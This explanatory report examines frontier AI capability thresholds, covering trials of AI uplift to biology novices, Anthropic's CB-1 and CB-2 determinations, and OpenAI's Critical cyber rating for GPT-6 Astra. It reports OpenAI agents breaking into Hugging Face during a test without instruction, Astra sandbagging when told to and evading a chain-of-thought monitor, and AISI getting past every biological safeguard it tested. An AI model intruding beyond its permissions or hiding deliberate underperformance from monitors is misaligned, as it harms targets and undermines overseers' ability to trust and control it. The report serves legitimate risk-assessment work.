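The cheapest tests of whether AI can help novices don't involve novices. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, developed with the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, a typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, gives the conditions and asks for the most likely cause. The developers wanted questions that a search engine could not answer, on matters that experienced scientists usually teach each other in person.

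Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. The test's developers sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication, and xAI responded by pledging to add virology safeguards to future versions of its model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that by 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

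Models have therefore passed this rule-out test, but their scores don't show how much of their knowledge reaches a user. When researchers at Scale AI, an American firm, gave the test to biology novices with help from models, the novices scored 28%, better than the virologists but only about half as well as the latest models working alone. The novices may have used weaker models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people fail to extract much of what a model knows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, accordingly describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

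### Written plans

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people more directly by comparing plans written with and without it. OpenAI published a test of this kind in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the same month, the think tank RAND published a study in which small teams planned fictional attacks over seven weeks, some with a chatbot and some without. Expert graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

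Those studies tested models that are now several generations old, and later results are very different. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology laboratory procedure. The group using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with the group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

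An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the other group's success rate was less than 4.7 times the internet group's. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 54% of the other group would have done so. If 50% of the internet group had, the other group's figure would be 82%. The whole confidence interval still lies well above one, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

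The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute checked the scores by having a selection of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory. This check shows that a written protocol can work, but not that the novice who produced it could carry it out successfully.

The institute also tested models on problems that arise during experiments. The most advanced models it tested scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored 44%. In mid-2025, models first outperformed experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a struggling novice might take. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed.

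### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public test of practical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so they roughly matched the people CB-1 describes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

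The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus. The organisers taught them safety but no techniques, and did not tell them which materials to use. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

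Other measures suggest that the models helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that novices with AI help could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to 2.6 times as likely. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence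 than a result on the main measure would have been.

### Why a doubling remains possible

Only nine people finished the central tasks, four in the group with models and five in the internet group, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the comparison considerably. If AI had doubled the internet group's success rate, about ten people in the group with models should have finished, but with numbers this small, bad luck could account for much of the shortfall. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI either doubling or halving the success rate.

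Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. They calculated that at the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

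The trial is more informative about very large effects. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 of the 77 would probably have done so. For the models and conditions tested, an effect that large is hard to reconcile with the results.

The models in the trial date from mid-2025. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 thirteen months after the trial finished, and the results do not establish an upper limit on how much it could help novices.

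The trial also differed from a real attempt. Participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they could study only during four-hour sessions and had four hours of training in using AI. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine. A determined person with more time and practice might get much more help from the same model.

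### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began. It applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started building these protections before it had a model that needed them, because it expected one soon. Starting early gave it the lead time that an alert threshold is meant to provide.

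Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers a range of biological tests, from knowledge questions to attacks on the model by experts. In one test, people without expertise in biological weapons wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also used a version of Claude without safeguards. Plans written with the internet alone scored 25% on average and those written with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated in advance that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would bring minimal extra risk and that five times or more would bring significant risk.

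The result was therefore below the threshold, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule the capability out. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models. Anthropic later called the decision to apply stricter safeguards precautionary, since it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with a basic scientific education.

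Treating a near miss as a warning was sensible, because the margin was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Inferring a greater risk from a better plan is harder. A plan that scores 63% instead of 25% does not make an attack 2.5 times as likely, since the person must still obtain materials and do the work. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial, where the estimated gain on a typical practical task was only 1.4-fold. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the smaller gain is consistent with some of the help with planning not carrying over to laboratory work.

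In July 2025, OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for a user. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Hindustan Times reports that Google also increased its precautions in 2025, and that all three companies could no longer rule out such help.

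Waiting for laboratory proof of uplift before adding any safeguards would have left Opus 4 without them for too long. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after the model's release, and their result was still inconclusive.

### The Claude models of autumn 2026

Anthropic still hasn't established that its models can do what CB-1 describes. In its summaries of recent model cards, Anthropic (2026) says it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having the capability because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" that way. In the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, the company says it is hard to know with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model, it described the help to people who otherwise lack the ability as "limited", but expressed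 some uncertainty.

Anthropic has nevertheless applied the CB-1 label to smaller models. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, is its fast, inexpensive model for tasks such as summarising documents. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the model's biological abilities. It scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic gave it the safeguards it uses for those models. This approach is cautious and takes little effort. But each new decision rests on a comparison with a model that Anthropic had classified without proof, so these comparisons cannot show whether the original classification was right.

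For the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion, that Opus 5.5 could not replace scarce experts and had not crossed it. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after reading only their abstracts, and made errors that a user without the right expertise would miss. Anthropic still applied broader safeguards that restrict some biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

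The CB-2 threshold has also changed, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the version Anthropic reported in May 2026, a model reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

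In June, Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* reported that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the older description, that finding would have looked much more like crossing the threshold. Under the new wording, a model can give skilled teams significant help and still fall below the threshold, as long as it cannot replace the best specialists.

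*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The conclusion depends mainly on the judgment of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources on an automated task involving RNA sequences, so the model's score may understate its ability. They also criticise Anthropic for disclosing no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had asked outsiders to assess other risks. That gap is serious because the threshold depends heavily on expert opinion and the company chooses the experts.

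### Practical skill and materials

Sceptics argue that tests of knowledge overstate the danger because making a weapon also takes materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for the best. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks present chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by enikos.gr. He is more concerned about specialised models trained directly on genetic data, which could help design new weapons.

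The laboratory trial partly supports the sceptics. Models that outscored virologists on exam questions did not noticeably raise the number of novices who finished the work, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for learning techniques such as keeping a culture free of contamination.

However, the trial casts doubt on the idea that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Growing cells is a standard example of a skill that supposedly requires a teacher, yet 55.3% of the novices managed it with only the internet. Many people with models struggled instead to assemble DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according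 to a notice in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. This suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

If novices fail because they lack practical skill, a more knowledgeable model may not help them much, but if the model's wrong answers are the cause, this barrier will weaken as models improve. The trial contains evidence of both problems but cannot show how much each contributed. If a new trial added Karnofsky's group of novices with a human adviser, failures in that group would suggest that a lack of practical skill was the cause.

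Hong and colleagues supplied all the materials the participants needed, so their trial did not measure how hard it would be for an attacker to obtain them. That difficulty depends largely on suppliers and governments. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in the journal *Science* listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

### What precaution costs and buys

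Safeguards can hinder legitimate science. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information people use to create a biological weapon also helps them create a vaccine. Filters that block weapons work will therefore sometimes block vaccine research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have responded by giving vetted users access to more advanced capabilities. A narrow filter with an exception for known researchers restricts much less legitimate work than withholding a model from everyone, so it is easier to justify when the evidence is uncertain.

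The UK AI Security Institute found ways to get past the biological safeguards of every system it tested, although the time its experts needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A novice would probably need far longer. Anyone can remove safeguards from models whose weights are public, and the institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay access to a dangerous capability more than they prevent it, and the delay is useful only if governments and suppliers use it to strengthen their own defences.

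The evidence supports targeted safeguards, because the possible harm is very large, tests of written plans show substantial help, and the only large laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of novices' success rate. It does not show that chatbots have made biological weapons accessible to amateurs, and the case for more burdensome restrictions is weaker. Governments should want a larger trial with current systems before they require developers to withhold such models altogether.

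Britain may be able to run such a trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its budget could cover a trial with several hundred participants, but the companies whose models it would test are also its largest potential funders. The lab should register its methods and success criteria before any results come in, and publish the results whatever they show.

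## Cyberattack and OpenAI's first Critical rating

Evaluators can test cyberattack capabilities more directly than biological weapons capabilities. They can let a model attack real software in an isolated laboratory, see whether the attack works, and report the flaw to the software's maker. After tests of this kind, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. Critical is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had never assigned it before.

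### Who or what would attack

A model could strengthen a weak attacker by writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, for someone who cannot write them. A strong attacker, such as a state intelligence service, already employs people who write exploits, and would use the model to work faster, more cheaply and on more targets at once. A model may also attack without human instruction, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

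Each threat model requires different evidence. An amateur can use a model that completes attacks alone just by stating a goal, so testing the model without human help gives good evidence of the danger from amateurs. For state attackers, evaluators need to measure how much time or money the model saves compared with using the state's own staff. If the concern is that a model will attack without being told to, evaluators also need to know its propensity to do so.

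OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines how far Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost and effort needed for a cyberattack, both for well-resourced attackers and for smaller operations. OpenAI considered three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. It separately considered attacks that Astra might start without an authorised request.

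Estimating the damage a capability could cause is harder. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted leaders in industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and their agenda includes building frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their effects on security and society.

### The wording of the thresholds

Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. The model might do this by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. A hardened target is a system set up to resist attack, for instance with extra protections switched on and unneeded features removed. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

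OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. The second is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

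Testers can check whether an exploit works and whether a person helped, but no test directly measures "many" or "hardened". Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same results if one takes "many" to mean five systems and the other takes it to mean fifty. The meaning of "hardened" matters even more, because High and Critical differ partly in whether the target is "reasonably hardened" or "hardened". "Novel" is also uncertain, because a technique that surprises the testers may be familiar to an intelligence service.

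### From the first warning to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and announced it on 7 August. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra met the definition of Critical, but as with biology in 2025, it treated the doubt as sufficient reason to act.

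OpenAI immediately restricted internal work by tightening network and tool access, strengthening protection of Astra's weights, and pausing internal activities that did not meet the new security requirements. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and alerted security staff to risky behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the case as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

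On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company linked the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, so the threshold was not the only cause.

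The warning about Astra led directly to narrower measures. OpenAI required its strictest security controls for work with the model and monitored Astra whenever it used tools, including outside training and evaluation. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to compliant environments. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

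OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but withheld its most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get them.

### Which evidence supported the rating

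Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. This public benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that repairs it, then tries to build an exploit.

That perfect score established little about the Critical threshold. The benchmark tests known flaws, but the threshold's condition on exploits requires unknown ones. The benchmark also awards full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves full control of the program. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that instead.

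OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control of the target program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and generated far less text. It also discovered and used two zero-days. These results were stronger because Astra could not have memorised the answers, but V8 is only one component of a browser.

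The expert assessment came closest to the definition. OpenAI's specialists asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser. They could supervise for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. After another 12 hours, the adapted attack worked against the public version. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

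OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. But once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the judgement had to depend mostly on the expert assessment, because that was the part of OpenAI's own testing in which Astra attacked complete, hardened products through unknown flaws and without help. Outsiders cannot easily check this assessment, because OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations. It had a good reason, since some systems may still be vulnerable, but readers have to accept the company's judgement of how hardened the targets were.

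*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security firm Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), tested the model on 226 challenges using current software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a database system, a browser component and a mobile phone, among other targets. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. In the browser test, the sandbox that normally contains such an attack was off.

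Neither Irregular's results nor OpenAI's expert assessment demonstrates zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. Irregular's results support "many" better than "hardened". OpenAI's assessment supports "hardened", but it describes only one browser and one operating system.

Differences in elicitation may explain part of the gap. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently. Failing all seven of the hardest challenges is weak evidence that a model cannot solve them. If each challenge counts as one independent trial, seven failures exclude only success rates above about 35%.

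Irregular also tested whether Astra could carry out long, multi-stage operations, which is relevant to the other Critical condition. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of ten scenarios. These results show that Astra can plan, but not that the targets were hardened or the strategies novel. The Critical rating was a reasonable precaution, though the evidence that was public in September did not prove that Astra fully met either condition.

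### What the British tests add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on whole attacks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

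The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had managed before. Ten attempts give only a rough measure of improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and from about 26% to 88% for 6, so luck could account for much of the difference.

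AISI also measures the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both models succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks, so AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to measure further progress.

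The change in the estimate greatly affects lead time. If a safeguard takes eight months to build and capability doubles every eight months, the alert threshold should be half the capability threshold. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, it should be about 31%. A developer who set an alert in November using AISI's estimate would have needed to lower it considerably three months later.

AISI spent five months building its next major test, a range named Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every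 time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% under those conditions.

Zero Energy is especially relevant to the Critical condition on novel strategies. AISI gave the models a goal but no hints, and did not deliberately plant a route to it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. AISI published its findings three months after OpenAI released the first of the two models.

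The meaning of "hardened" is uncertain here too. AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach on their own. The network had automated defences, but nobody was monitoring it or responding to the attack. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and more computing power or better software around the model might improve them.

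Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test is therefore better evidence of danger to ordinary organisations than to the best-defended ones, which are the Critical threshold's main concern.

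### The same skill for attackers and defenders

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner. AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud computing system. For less than £150, one of them found a way for an ordinary user to access other people's data. The attack required five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. During OpenAI's expert assessment, Astra likewise wrote reports and fixes for the flaws it found. A ban on models with these skills would prevent such defensive work.

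Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders can patch the flaws they find, since an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. A cloud company can patch its servers within hours, but a factory may depend on old equipment whose maker no longer supplies patches. The same model could therefore make the cloud company safer and the factory less safe. Haigh advised organisations to patch flaws within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor.

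OpenAI responded with graded access, which gives users more or fewer capabilities depending on how much the company trusts them. Ordinary users get Astra with its full cyber safeguards, and the model refuses even more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Organisations and individuals that pass OpenAI's checks can apply for Daybreak Blue, a version for defensive work. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first.

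OpenAI measured how much this changes what users can do. Defenders often need a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks of this kind with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks like those security teams run on their own networks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate set of advanced cyber requests beyond the program's intended scope, Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

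The safeguards in graded access may interrupt legitimate users even when their work has nothing to do with security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Graded access can also fail if someone steals a trusted user's account or splits an attack into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's threat model includes both possibilities.

As in biology, these controls help only until models with public weights catch up. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. TechInformed reported that its average run reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Restricting Astra therefore gives defenders perhaps a half-year head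 start.

### Whether a Critical model should have been released

Supporters of OpenAI's decision can point out that the Critical threshold calls for stronger safeguards and does not prohibit release. OpenAI released Astra two days after the formal designation, but it had been preparing for almost four weeks, so the two-day gap is a poor measure of its caution. It had also made a real sacrifice by delaying development, and its safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers, add to those refusals. Four outside firms also tried to bypass the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

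Withholding the model completely would have denied defenders its help while competitors kept developing similar capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that even in August, OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

Critics can reply that a warning is weak if the company that receives it also decides when the danger is under control. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted in August that the pause would survive commercial pressure, and noted that there was no referee. OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient on the advice of the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and the full safeguards report remains internal. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were good enough for release, it was still running a new round of attacks on them.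 It had already said that it would revise the framework itself.

One safeguard, monitoring Astra for misbehaviour, also had a known weakness. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only Astra's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system in the released product also examines the model's actions, and a monitor of that kind caught every attack in another OpenAI test. But OpenAI acknowledges that its system may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after some harm has occurred.

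Graded access was a better response than a ban, given Astra's value to defenders and its short lead over open models. The quick release does not show that the threshold was weak. The more serious problem is that OpenAI requires its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no public figure for what is sufficient, so outsiders cannot tell which result would have blocked Astra's release. OpenAI could fix this by publishing, before it tests its next model, the rate of successful bypasses or missed attacks that would delay a launch, and by letting an outside body check the results before release.

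## Calculating a threshold from a risk model

Unlike OpenAI, regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants publish figures for the risk they consider acceptable. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The British nuclear regulator considers the annual risk of death to a member of the public from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

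Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that AI developers and their regulators should also state how much risk they will accept. A risk threshold might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold instead concerns one cause of that harm. Lawmakers also use thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can measure compute early and easily, but it is such a poor guide to harm that Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.

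Risk thresholds are hard to rely on because nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise developers to state a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide on general requirements for power plants.

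Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds chosen this way may be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or defences may improve. They may also be inconsistent, so that a company unintentionally accepts far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Estimating both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, would show the difference.

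### A worked example

A risk model, in this sense, is a calculation that links a capability to an amount of harm. The simplest kind multiplies three numbers:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt a type of cyberattack five times a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If a regulator will tolerate $300 million a year and AI affects only the chance of success, the loss reaches the limit when that chance triples to 6%. The capability threshold is therefore the level of skill at which a model makes attackers three times as likely to succeed, and evaluators have to work out which test result corresponds to it.

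The estimated number of attempts may be wrong, since attackers don't report their failures. If the true number is 50 a year, the expected loss without AI is $1 billion, which already exceeds the tolerance. If criminals make only one attempt every two years, the expected loss is $10 million and the threshold rises to a thirtyfold uplift, or a 60% chance of success.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that where AI worsens an existing danger, the limit should usually apply to the marginal risk, meaning the loss that AI adds. This avoids holding a developer responsible for losses that would occur anyway. The last column of the table applies the $300 million limit to this marginal risk.

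| Attempts per year | Expected loss without AI | Uplift allowed if the limit covers all losses | Uplift allowed if the limit covers added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 million | 30 times | 31 times |
| 5 | $100 million | 3 times | 4 times |
| 50 | $1 billion | None, because the limit is already exceeded | 1.3 times |

Counting only added losses gives every row a usable threshold, but the thresholds still range from 1.3 to 31. The threshold depends largely on the input that is known least precisely.

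AI may also change the other inputs. If it doubled the number of attempts in the original example, the allowed uplift in success would fall from 3 to 1.5. If each successful attack also did 50% more damage, the expected loss would reach $300 million even if the success rate did not rise.

### Five experts and one step of an attack

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to estimate these inputs for real attacks. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), considered a criminal group that tricks its way into a large American company with targeted emails, installs malicious software, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The risk model had six parts: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three successive steps, and the damage. The pilot covered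 only the second step, creating and installing the malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at that step at 25% without AI.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle gives a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts to assume it was the hardest puzzle an AI model could solve, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help.

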